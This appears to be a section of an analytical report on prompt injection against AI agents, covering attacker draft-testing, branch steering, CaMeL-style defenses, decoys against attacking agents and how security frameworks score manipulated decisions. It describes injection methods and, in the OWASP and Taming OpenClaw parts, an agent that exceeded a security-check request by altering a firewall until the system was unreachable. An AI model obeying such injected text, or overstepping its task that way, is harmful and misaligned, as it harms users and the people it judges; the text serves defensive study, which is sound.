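Another difference is that many organizations use copies of the same model. Suppose a dishonest applicant sends 100 employers a CV containing a trick that works on one human recruiter in ten. About ten recruiters will fall for it. If all 100 employers instead use the same model with similar instructions, the trick may work on almost all of them or almost none. In Keuper's test, an extreme example, the same passage worked on GPT-5-mini for all 1,000 papers. But identical copies don't always fail together. In Zhu and colleagues' test,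 the order to award full marks worked on the same model for some papers but not for most, so the surrounding text and instructions matter too.

The applicant can also test their wording in advance. Say each draft has a 10% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. Someone who tries 20 drafts will find at least one that works with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Attackers can test drafts in private, using their own account, and send only the one that worked. Trying 20 drafts on a human recruiter would take months and probably attract attention. A phone scammer calling a company gets one chance with each employee, and a failed attempt may alert the others.

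Some evidence suggests that attackers benefit from testing an injection before using it. Gharami and colleagues summarize an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on 100 conference papers, in which the attackers repeatedly revised a hidden instruction using feedback from a substitute AI reviewer. Within a few rounds, they could push ratings close to the maximum. The revised instructions worked only partly on other models, so it helps an attacker to know which model the target uses. Private tests are also less reliable because the target's own instructions to the model are usually secret.

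Identical copies also help defenders, because a developer who fixes a weakness in a model can fix it for every customer at once. A company that wants its clerks to stop accepting a certain kind of fake invoice has to train each of them, and some will forget. GPT-5-mini obeyed the order to award full marks about half as often as GPT-4o-mini did. That improvement may not last, because attackers can start testing new wording on a corrected model the day it comes out.

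## What defenses can and cannot guarantee

Because attackers can keep testing new wording, some engineers have stopped relying on the model to resist hostile text. They assume that such text will sometimes work and limit what the agent can do when it does. This has produced strong guarantees about which actions an agent can take, but much weaker protection for its judgments.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

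The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in her last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter:

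1. The planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter runs this program line by line. It fetches the e-mail but never shows it to the planning model.
3. To get the address, the interpreter passes the e-mail to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model can only return a value, which must have the form of an e-mail address.
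4. The interpreter records that the address came from the e-mail and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule. It may write to an address the user already trusts, but must ask her about an unfamiliar one.

Suppose the e-mail contains an order to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The planning model never receives the order, and its program has no line for forwarding mail. The order may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for carrying it out. The stranger could still get the quarantined model to return his address instead of Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 had this flaw, and CaMeL's tracking and rules are meant to fix it.

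None of this requires either model to recognize an attack. Willison considers that essential, because a detector that catches 99% of attacks leaves attackers free to search for the other 1%. However, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who have to approve too many requests may start approving all of them.

### Why a biased ranking passes every check

Now suppose the user asks for whichever of the two printers will cost less over 5,000 pages. The planning model writes a program that opens both product pages, has the quarantined model output "A" or "B", and buys the chosen printer from an approved shop for no more than $200. The seller of printer A then tries two attacks.

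| Check | An order to send the seller the user's contacts | Praise that makes the quarantined model choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action in the plan? | No | Yes, the plan allows either purchase |
| Does the answer have the right form? | No, only "A" or "B" is allowed | Yes |
| Does everything go where it may? | The contacts never leave | Yes, the money goes to an approved shop |
| What happens? | The attack fails | The user buys the printer that costs $40 more |

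The interpreter records that the answer "A" came from untrusted pages. But an honest answer of "B" would come from the same pages, so a rule against untrusted answers would stop the agent from buying any printer. A reviewing agent has the same problem, because every score from 1 to 10 is permitted.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls a broader version of this problem "branch steering". The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans need a branch for every pop-up and login page that might appear. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for simpler office tasks. Even if an attacker can't add a branch, they can use false content to choose which one the agent follows.

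In one test, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The researchers then had a second model check what the first one reported seeing. An advertisement with subtly altered pixels got past this check even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms. CaMeL alone used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the version with the extra check used 6.57 times as many.

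*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. Branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the two-model design. The paper's defense, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything, such as which sites it may contact and what values a payment may contain. Separate software then checks every outgoing request. With COBRA, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

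That result is less relevant to judgment than it looks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the harmful action breaks one of the plan's limits. If the plan permits both printers, an attack that makes the agent choose the wrong one wouldn't count. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA has similar gaps. It can't detect whether a comment it allows the agent to post is offensive, and it may be unable to distinguish a shop's real price from a similar-looking one in an advertisement.

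Planning without seeing the screen also lowers performance. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate tasks to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that a group of agents can be insecure even when each one runs CaMeL.

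In one example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then tells a notification agent to send Julie a summary. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the information to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handle this instruction as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator's message to the notification agent includes the summary, which contains the instruction, and the notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model therefore reads the instruction and adds the e-mail to its plan.

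The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely by model, from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 36.1% with GPT-4.1.

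Running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the first drop was 13.4 points and the second was less than one, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

Multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent branch steering, and its isolation can make judgment worse, because shielding a planner from hostile text also hides evidence that something has gone wrong. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the period the user had asked about and returned data for a nearby period. The coordinator carried on with the wrong data because its plan was already fixed.

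### An audit of eleven defenses

Qu and colleagues assessed how well eleven defenses protect the four kinds of integrity. Besides judgment and data flow, the four include instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to a real instruction from the user, and tool integrity, which requires installed software to do only what it declares. Five of the defenses are for OpenClaw, a system for running personal agents with add-ons that anyone can contribute.

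| Defense | Instructions | Data flow | Judgment | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which look for injected instructions | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield and DRIFT, which compare actions with the user's task | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent, which applies written rules to tool use | Partial | Guaranteed where a rule applies | None | None |
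| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw, which confines the agent and its add-ons | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R, which checks actions and add-ons | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, which combine several methods | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

"Full" means that the defense provably enforces the property, and "partial" means that an attacker could get around it. None of the eleven defenses fully protects judgment, and six, including CaMeL, don't protect it at all. The detectors are rated partial because some attacks on judgment use an explicit instruction, which a detector might find and remove, but they don't help against a paper that only describes its own work as brilliant.

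The difference comes from what each property protects. Software can keep an instruction separate from a web page, or label a password and track it from one tool to the next. No software can keep a reviewer's judgment separate from the paper, because the judgment has to be based on the paper.

These ratings come from an analysis of how the defenses are supposed to work, not from attacks on them, and even the full ratings may be generous in practice. Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labeled as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. Engineers could fix that flaw in the program, but CaMeL's lack of protection for judgment is part of its design.

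### Whether a full guarantee is possible

There is a simple argument that nobody can guarantee that an agent will judge well. To make useful decisions, the agent has to rely on what it reads, and an attacker writes some of that. A filter could remove the attacker's influence without losing useful information only if it could reliably tell relevant content from irrelevant content, which takes the same judgment the filter is meant to protect.

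*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, a filter much faster than the model can't catch every harmful prompt. Roughly, an attacker can disguise a harmful prompt as a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless prompt. The theorem doesn't show that every model has this weakness, and it concerns harmful requests rather than biased verdicts. It also doesn't rule out an effective filter that is as slow and capable as the model.

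*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a "wrapper" that rewrites prompts before a model sees them. Let f(x) measure how badly the model behaves when it receives prompt x, and call x safe if f(x) is below a limit τ. The wrapper D should leave safe prompts alone, so D(x) = x for all of them. It should also be continuous, which means that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Now imagine moving gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The wrapper changes nothing before the border, and because it can't make a sudden jump, it also leaves the prompt b on the border unchanged. Then

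f(D(b)) = f(b) = τ,

which isn't below the limit, so the wrapper has let an unsafe prompt through.

A prompt exactly on the border may do little harm, although the paper shows that under further conditions a whole region stays unsafe. The more important restriction is that the theorem applies only to continuous defenses. It does not cover a defense that blocks a suspicious prompt outright or sends it to a person, because either response introduces a discontinuous jump.

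The reply that reliable institutions are also made up of fallible people affects each step of the argument differently.

Every decision depends on some data, but the decision-maker can sometimes use data that an attacker can't write. A lender can ignore an applicant's letter and use its own record of past repayments, and a recruiter can give candidates a supervised test. This works until the decision-maker needs information that only the applicant has, which is why recruiters ask for CVs.

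Attackers rarely control every input to a decision. Suppose a buyer asks five laboratories to measure a printer's ink cost and uses the median, the middle value when the results are in order. Three honest laboratories report 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 cents per page. If the seller bribes the other two, the median is guaranteed to stay between 3.9 and 4.1 whatever they report, and the buyer doesn't have to work out who is lying. The guarantee fails if the seller bribes a third laboratory, or if several of the laboratories are secretly one company. The method also requires results that can be put in order, and there is no obvious way to do that with five essays on whether a paper deserves publication.

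Separating relevant from irrelevant content is hard in general but easy for some tasks. For example, software that compares printers could accept only three numbers from each seller (the price, the ink cost per page and the number of pages included) and do the arithmetic itself. Praise for a printer then could not affect the result, though a false number still could.

The argument therefore rules out an unconditional guarantee for an agent that judges free text from strangers, but not one that depends on assumptions, such as an honest majority of sources. Institutions don't have an unconditional guarantee either, since banks pay false invoices and courts convict innocent people. They manage by making errors less common, allowing appeals and punishing liars, and these measures are also possible when agents make the decisions.

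### Lowering the risk for agents

Detectors and warnings to the model are the easiest defenses to add. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines filters with a "fence", which marks a CV as data and tells the model never to follow instructions inside it. On 104 synthetic documents, the filters alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while the fence alone stopped them all. But Barach largely assumed that fences work, because the test used a simulated screener that looked for instructions outside the fence. A real language model can still follow instructions inside it.

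*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a pattern of internal activity associated with treating text as an instruction while the model reads text from a tool. Across five models, attacks in a standard test succeeded 10% to 49% of the time without the defense and 0.6% to 7.9% of the time with it. The models kept at least 93% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. Against an attacker who adapted to the defense, the success rate fell from about 70% to 18% on the two models tested most thoroughly.

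CounterSteer was less effective when attackers tried to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of an e-mail. It resisted 13 of 18 such attempts. Here, the researchers' probes could detect the model's decision only as the model wrote the detail, not while it read the hostile text. A manipulated verdict is also a wrong value in a permitted action, so it may be similarly hard to prevent. CounterSteer suppresses obedience to instructions, so there is little reason to expect it to help against false evidence.

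Structured inputs remove more of the attacker's options. If a recruiter's software reduces each résumé to fields such as degree and years of experience, a hidden instruction or a line of praise should disappear. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them. The same study found that invented qualifications could work more reliably than instructions, because many systems already convert résumés into fields before scoring them. Structured inputs therefore push attackers toward lying, which is still an improvement where someone can check the claims, for instance by asking the university.

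An agent can also judge the same material twice, once as written and once after another program has paraphrased it or removed everything unrelated to the user's criteria. If the verdicts differ, a person should review the decision. This applies the test for judgment integrity to a live decision and takes roughly twice the computation. Paraphrasing may disrupt wording that an attacker has carefully tuned, but an accurate paraphrase of "experts consider this the best printer" still praises the printer.

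Repetition helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%. If they are copies of one model and the same sentence misleads all three, the error rate stays at 20%. Different models help only as far as their weaknesses differ, and the altered advertisement in Foerster and colleagues' experiment got past two.

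Checking claims against independent sources is a more direct defense against false ones. For example, models stopped trusting the fake DeBank site once they could compare it with the real one. Whoever runs the agent should choose these sources in advance, because an attacker who can influence search results can also plant sources that confirm the false claim.

The most dependable measures limit what a bad decision can cause. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple program that searched a model's replies for known secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. It worked because the program had a list of the secrets and attackers couldn't use prompts to stop it from checking that list. Nobody can write a similar list of wrong recommendations, since "buy printer A" is sometimes correct.

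But a fixed program can cap the damage. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases a year, hostile text misleads it in 2% of them, and no purchase can exceed $50, the yearly loss is at most $1,000. The $50 limit holds even if the agent's judgment is poor. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper that recommends a similar trade-off, with designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A recruiter could similarly let the model choose whom to interview but not whom to hire. This protects the employer more than it protects a candidate whom the model wrongly rejects.

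### Checks, warnings and training for people

People who approve payments can use similar methods, such as calling a supplier on a number already on file. They then rely on evidence a swindler probably doesn't control instead of evidence he supplied. The case for these calls rests mostly on examples such as the Arup fraud, so it's hard to say what share of frauds they prevent. They also don't help when the real supplier is lying.

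Dual approval depends on how independent the two approvers are. Suppose each misses 30% of false invoices. If they work separately, both miss only 9%. If the second approver simply trusts the first half the time, the figure rises to

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195,

or about 20%. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, review research that gives reasons to worry about this. People give more weight to sources that seem to have authority, group discussions can draw on a biased sample of the available information, and teams make worse decisions remotely than in person. Clark and Wilson's division of tasks is probably safer, for example with one person checking the order and another telephoning the supplier.

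A delay gives people time to have doubts and banks time to stop the money. According to the FBI's 2023 report on internet crime, its recovery team tried to stop 3,008 fraudulent transactions worth $758 million that year and froze $538 million, or 71%. Those were cases the FBI had a chance to act on, so the rate for all frauds must be lower. Delays also inconvenience honest suppliers, which is a reason to reserve them for large payments and new accounts.

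The evidence on warnings is mixed. A review by Allred and colleagues reports that warning people that information may be false makes them less likely to believe a statement just because they have seen it before. Deliberating more also helps people spot false headlines. Corrections have limited effect because false information can keep influencing people's judgments after they learn it was wrong. Better judgment doesn't always change behavior. In one study the review describes, people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. In the e-book experiment, a warning and labels only slightly reduced the share of people choosing a promoted book.

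Field trials of phishing training have been discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for a message had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who received none. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who finished an interactive lesson did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

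In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain and colleagues followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The training page shown after an employee clicked a phishing link didn't make employees more resistant, and it may have made them more susceptible, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security. Warnings on suspicious e-mails helped. A button for reporting them also helped, because a few alert employees could expose a campaign quickly enough to protect everyone else.

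Both trials measured whether people clicked on links or did something similarly risky, which is a simpler decision than judging whether an invoice is genuine. Training might work better for clerks who handle invoices every day and can learn what to check, but an employer shouldn't rely on it when a phone call could verify the invoice.

### Decoys that mislead attackers

When an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a network, the defender can also exploit the agent's poor judgment, because the defender controls much of what the agent reads. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed misdirecting such agents, exposing them with bait and trapping them in loops.

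Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a large test of this idea. Tracebit, which sells decoys, gave seven AI models limited access to an Amazon cloud environment and two hours to reach objectives such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. It then added nine kinds of misleading material, including a fake security report that described the real targets as traps. The comparison covers 773 runs.

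Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported that the decoys cut attack success by up to 91%. That figure is the drop in the average number of objectives reached per run, from 2.48 to 0.23, when Tracebit used all nine techniques together. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 99% to 19%, a more useful measure for a defender who must prevent every breach. Four models never succeeded in 40 runs against the combined decoys, while OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of ten.

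The fake report is the most informative part about agents' judgment. On its own, it cut those four models' successful runs from 39 out of 40 to 2. Some agents accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. A shopping agent that believes an invented laboratory test makes a similar mistake, because it relies on an unverified document to answer a question it could have investigated.

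However, stopping is sometimes reasonable for an intruder. Touching a trap alerts the defender, so even an unverified warning deserves some weight. An honest agent can usually consult sources outside the attacker's control, which these agents mostly couldn't do. Tracebit ran only about ten tests per model in each condition and has a commercial interest in the result.

An earlier study, Tracebit's *Context bombs*, is weaker evidence about how decoys affect an agent's judgment. Its decoys contained text that triggered a model's safety rules. Complete takeovers fell from 36% of runs to 1%, but the agents had mostly refused to continue rather than misread the evidence.

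Tracebit found that more capable models were harder to deceive, although decoys still slowed them down. With decoys, Astra spent an average of 81 minutes per run instead of 9 and reached 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. If developers train models to be more skeptical of what they read, shopping agents should become harder to mislead, but so should the agents that attackers use.

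## How security frameworks classify and score attacks on decisions

Organizations can rarely install every defense at once, so many security teams use severity scores to decide what to fix first. The best-known source of these scores is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It is maintained by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams. CVSS measures damage by the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so whether a manipulated hiring decision scores zero can depend on how an analyst interprets "integrity".

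### Scoring a hidden sentence with CVSS

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* combines two numbers, one for how easy a flaw is to exploit and one for its impact. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without special conditions, an account or any action by a user, and that affects only the system containing it. Then

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

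The last four numbers are the weights for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user action. The other part is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A are the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for "none", 0.22 for "low" or 0.56 for "high". If only integrity suffers, the part in square brackets is simply I. The analyst adds the two results and rounds up to one decimal place. But if the impact is zero, the score is also zero, however easy the flaw is to exploit.

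| Integrity impact | Impact | Impact plus exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not used | 0.0 | None |
| Low | 1.41 | 5.30 | 5.3 | Medium |
| High | 3.60 | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |

Suppose a recruiter's model follows an instruction hidden in a CV. One analyst could score the flaw 0.0 because nobody modified any data. Another could score it 5.3 because the candidate caused a false verdict in the recruiter's records but controlled only that entry. A third could score it 7.5 because the system exists to produce these verdicts, so even one false entry is serious.

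The specification partly supports each of them. It defines integrity as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", which a false verdict damages, but it describes "low" and "high" impact in terms of modified data. The score would be much less disputed if the sentence had made the model e-mail the other applicants' CVs to the candidate. That would be a high impact on confidentiality, which scores 7.5.

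Existing practice suggests that misleading text can count as at least a low impact. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-6429* describes a flaw that let attackers deceive users by putting their own words into error messages in the browser. Its integrity impact is rated low, and it scores 4.3 rather than 5.3 because a user has to do something first. The hidden sentence would also score 4.3 if a recruiter had to start the ranking. The precedent isn't exact, since those attackers changed what someone else's website displayed, while the candidate wrote only their own CV.

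Analysts also disagree about ordinary flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares ratings by VulDB, a company that catalogs flaws, with NIST's. For one flaw, they agreed on seven of the eight ratings, but VulDB rated the integrity impact low and NIST rated it high. If both saw no effect on availability, VulDB's score would be 4.3 and NIST's would be 6.5.

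FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) doesn't settle the matter. It keeps the old definition of integrity and adds that an attacker harms it by causing "unauthorized modification of system data". The recruiter's model was authorized to write its verdict, so this wording slightly supports the analyst's choice of "none". Version 4.0 also rates the effects on other systems separately, which gives six impact ratings instead of three. The scoring code from FIRST and Red Hat (2023) still returns 0.0 if all six are "none".

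For the same easily exploited flaw, version 4.0 gives 6.9 if the only impact is a low impact on integrity, and 8.7 if that impact is high. Choosing "low" over "none" therefore adds 6.9 points, compared with 5.3 in the earlier version. When no impact is high, the code gives one low rating the same score as six, so a flaw that only alters a single verdict gets 6.9, as does one that also leaks some data and slows other systems down.

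An organization can adjust its scores to reflect how much it depends on integrity. Under CVSS version 3.1, a recruiter who considers integrity especially important multiplies the integrity rating by 1.5, which raises an overall score of 5.3 to 6.1. But a rating of "none" counts as zero, so multiplying it can't correct the score if an analyst chose "none" by mistake.

CVSS is deliberately narrow. Version 4.0 excludes monetary losses, and its safety rating covers only physical injury, so a good applicant's lost job does not affect the score. CVSS also rates only flaws in technology, so the Arup fraud, in which employees' software worked normally, would have no score. These limits are reasonable for a technical scale, and NVD warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk, but people use the scores to make decisions. The payment card industry's external security scans generally fail a system that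 has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, so a score of 5.3 would force a repair and a score of 0.0 would not.

### Where STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP put it

STRIDE, a checklist devised at Microsoft in 1999, helps analysts identify threats before scoring them. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and considers which of the six threats could happen at each point.

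The first five STRIDE categories don't fit a candidate who hides a sentence in their own CV. The sixth, elevation of privilege, fits quite well, because the candidate was entitled only to apply for the job but gained the power to decide who got an interview. It fits badly if the candidate adds only praise, because applicants are allowed to praise themselves, although praise alone can also change a model's ranking.

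STRIDE has a larger gap when a person reads the CV. In a common version of the method, people are "external entities", and the analyst checks them only for spoofing and repudiation. The analyst asks whether someone could impersonate the recruiter, or whether she could deny having approved a candidate, but not whether a candidate could deceive her.

MITRE ATLAS catalogs attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and method. It classifies the hidden sentence as indirect prompt injection, in which the model finds the instruction in outside material. White text on a white background also counts as prompt obfuscation, and the consequences fall under "external harms". These categories describe the attacker's route well, and the catalog also lists defenses. But "external harms" only sorts damage into kinds, such as financial or reputational, and doesn't identify the decision that went wrong or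 how much harm it caused.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of the ten most important risks for several kinds of software. Its 2025 list for language-model applications, the closest to the recruiter's case, ranks prompt injection first. In one example from the prompt injection entry, a model combines instructions split across a résumé and recommends the candidate despite the résumé's actual contents. The entry also mentions manipulation of critical decisions as a possible effect.

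OWASP's newer list for AI agents begins with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes an agent's objectives or how it chooses between actions. Another entry, "human-agent trust exploitation", covers a recruiter who accepts a manipulated recommendation because she trusts the agent. The sentence hidden in the CV could go under either, although the agent's goal arguably never changed, because it was still trying to rank the candidates. A false but persuasive claim in a CV is harder to place, since the "misinformation" entry in the language-model list mainly covers falsehoods the model itself produces.

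Aydin matches seven weaknesses in AI reasoning to entries in the OWASP language-model list and ATLAS, and some of the matches are poor. One weakness is that a model may overlook an important fact buried in irrelevant text. Aydin matches this to "unbounded consumption", which is about excessive use of computing resources, but a few pages of padding could hide the fact without using much computing power. Another weakness is that a model may accept a false claim planted in its source material. Aydin matches this partly to "improper output handling", which concerns software that trusts what a model produces. A team that followed this match would check the model's output, even though the false claim came from the source material.

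A framework can also list decisions separately. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into initialization, input, inference, decision and execution, and describes threats at each stage. It also includes the agent's decision-making in its definition of integrity. In its main example of a failed decision, an agent asked for a basic security check went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed justifiable on its own, and the failure required no attacker.

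That is a bad decision, but the harm came from actions the user hadn't asked for. The other threats Deng and colleagues list at this stage, such as hijacked goals and the choice of dangerous tools, are similar. A reviewing agent that gives a paper 8 instead of 5 uses no dangerous tool and pursues the right goal, so the attack would be easy to miss even in a framework with a stage for decisions.

### DISARM and an organization's risk register

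DISARM is a catalog of the tactics of influence operations, with a structure borrowed from MITRE's catalogs of computer attacks. One part divides an operation into stages, from planning and preparation to execution and assessment of the results, and lists techniques for each, such as creating fake accounts, giving them believable personalities and flooding a discussion with messages. Another part lists countermeasures.

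The catalog is useful for comparing cases. An analyst could describe the messages to Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, in the same terms as DRAGONBRIDGE's posts about Lynas, even though the targets had little in common. Rushing and colleagues suggest using DISARM to specify what the attacker can do in a training exercise.

An organization usually records its risks in a risk register, with a likelihood, possible loss, owner and planned response for each. "Attackers create fake personas" is a DISARM technique, but it wouldn't make a good entry because it doesn't identify what the organization might do wrong. Rushing and colleagues recommend defining a cognitive attack's objective by its target, time window and consequences for decisions, which would supply some of the missing information.

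A usable entry for a software project might read "Strangers could pressure our only maintainer into sharing control of the code". The possible loss is a malicious release that reaches every user. A company that depends on the software could own the risk and pay for a second maintainer, and the project could require both maintainers to approve anyone new. DISARM would help the project's members imagine how the pressure might work, but they would have to identify the loss, the owner and the safeguards themselves. Targets also can't carry out many of DISARM's countermeasures on their own. Lynas could report fake accounts, for example, but only the social media platforms could remove them.

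### STPA-Sec and the purchasing agent

An analyst using STPA-Sec begins with the harmful decision and works back to the attacker. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed the method at MIT from STPA, which Leveson created to prevent accidents in complex systems. In both methods, a "controller" is a person or program that directs something else based on a picture of that thing's current state. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong. A pilot who believes the aircraft is higher than it is may fly into a hill even if every part of the aircraft works.

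The analyst first lists the losses that matter and diagrams who controls what, then looks for unsafe commands. A controller can give a harmful command, fail to give a necessary one, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. For each case, the analyst works out what the controller would have to believe to act that way and what could cause that belief. In STPA-Sec, the possible causes include someone deliberately creating that belief.

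Suppose a company lets an agent buy 200 printers, each of which will print 5,000 pages. Over that many pages, printer A really costs $320 and printer B costs $280.

| Step | Result for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company pays more than it needs to |
| Unsafe decision | The agent orders 200 of printer A, which costs an extra $8,000 |
| False belief | Printer A is cheaper over 5,000 pages |
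| Inputs that could create it | A false claim about ink on A's page, an invented laboratory test, a false note in the agent's memory, or an out-of-date price for B |
| Constraint | The agent may order at most five printers of a new model until staff have measured its ink use and confirmed the total cost |

If the claim about ink is false, the company will find out from the measurement after five printers, having overspent by about $200 instead of $8,000. The constraint works even if no one recognizes the lie or knows which of the four inputs was at fault. It also requires a manager to arrange the measurement and decide whether to release the rest of the order.

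The table covers only one kind of unsafe command. The agent could also fail to order printers because a false stock report shows that the office has plenty, or order them too late because a seller's page lists the wrong delivery time. Preventing these failures would require other constraints, such as a weekly count of the printers in stock.

A language model doesn't fit STPA-Sec perfectly. An engineer can look up the temperature a thermostat has stored and the rule it follows to find out which is wrong. If the agent buys printer A after reading that experts admire it, it may have the cost wrong, or it may have the cost right and give too much weight to the praise. STPA-Sec can cover both faults, because the analyst also considers how a controller chooses its commands. But the engineer can't easily tell which fault occurred, so it's better to choose a constraint that works in either case,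 as the trial order does.

STPA-Sec's results also depend on whether the analysts think of the right false beliefs, and a large system can produce a very long list. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a manager with money for only two constraints would need another way to choose them.

### What the CIA+TA scores measure

Aydin's CIA+TA framework, which adds trust and autonomy to the triad, includes a formula meant to provide such estimates:

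Inherent risk = norm(E × I × κ).

E is the share of attacks that succeeded on the median of the seven models tested. I is the impact of a successful attack. The letter κ (kappa) is meant to represent how susceptible a type of model is. The function "norm" rescales the results so that the lowest of the seven weaknesses gets 0 and the highest gets 10. To find the risk that remains after a defense, Aydin multiplies this score by the share of attacks that still get through.

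| Weakness | Attack success (E) | κ | Risk before defense | Risk after defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much text hides what matters | 93.3% | 1.071 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| Emotional framing changes the answer | 94.4% | 1.029 | 9.64 | 9.41 |
| Model accepts a planted false claim | 55.9% | 1.132 | 5.21 | 6.87 |
| Model adopts a role that overrides its rules | 21.7% | 1.077 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The biggest problem is that Aydin sets I to 1 for every weakness. The scores therefore don't reflect harm, and a model that recommends lunch would get the same score as one that recommends surgery. They mostly restate attack success rates on a different scale.

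The coefficient κ measures how much the seven models differ, which isn't what its description suggests either. Aydin divides the 75th percentile of the models' success rates by the median. The result is the same for all seven models, so it can't show whether a company's own model is unusually easy to fool. Testing that model, as the guidelines tell companies to do, would be more informative.

Because of the rescaling, the weakest attack has a risk of 0.00, even though it succeeded more than a fifth of the time. Multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so its risk would stay at 0.00 even if a defense made the attack succeed every time.

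Scores can also change even if the attack and the model stay the same. If Aydin added an eighth weakness with a value of 0.10 before rescaling, the risk from planted false claims would rise from 5.21 to about 5.9 before the defense, and from 6.87 to about 7.8 after it. The second increase would move the risk from the paper's "conditional deployment" band to "high-risk deployment", though Aydin says the band thresholds are only illustrative.

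Two decimal places are also too many for the amount of data. The weakness with the fewest tests had 630 trials. If Aydin divided them evenly among seven models and three conditions, each success rate came from 30 trials. For a true rate of 56%, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. Taking the median of seven models should reduce the uncertainty, but not enough to make the difference between 9.34 and 9.41 meaningful. The success rates also aren't quite comparable, because one counts invented references and another counts changed recommendations.

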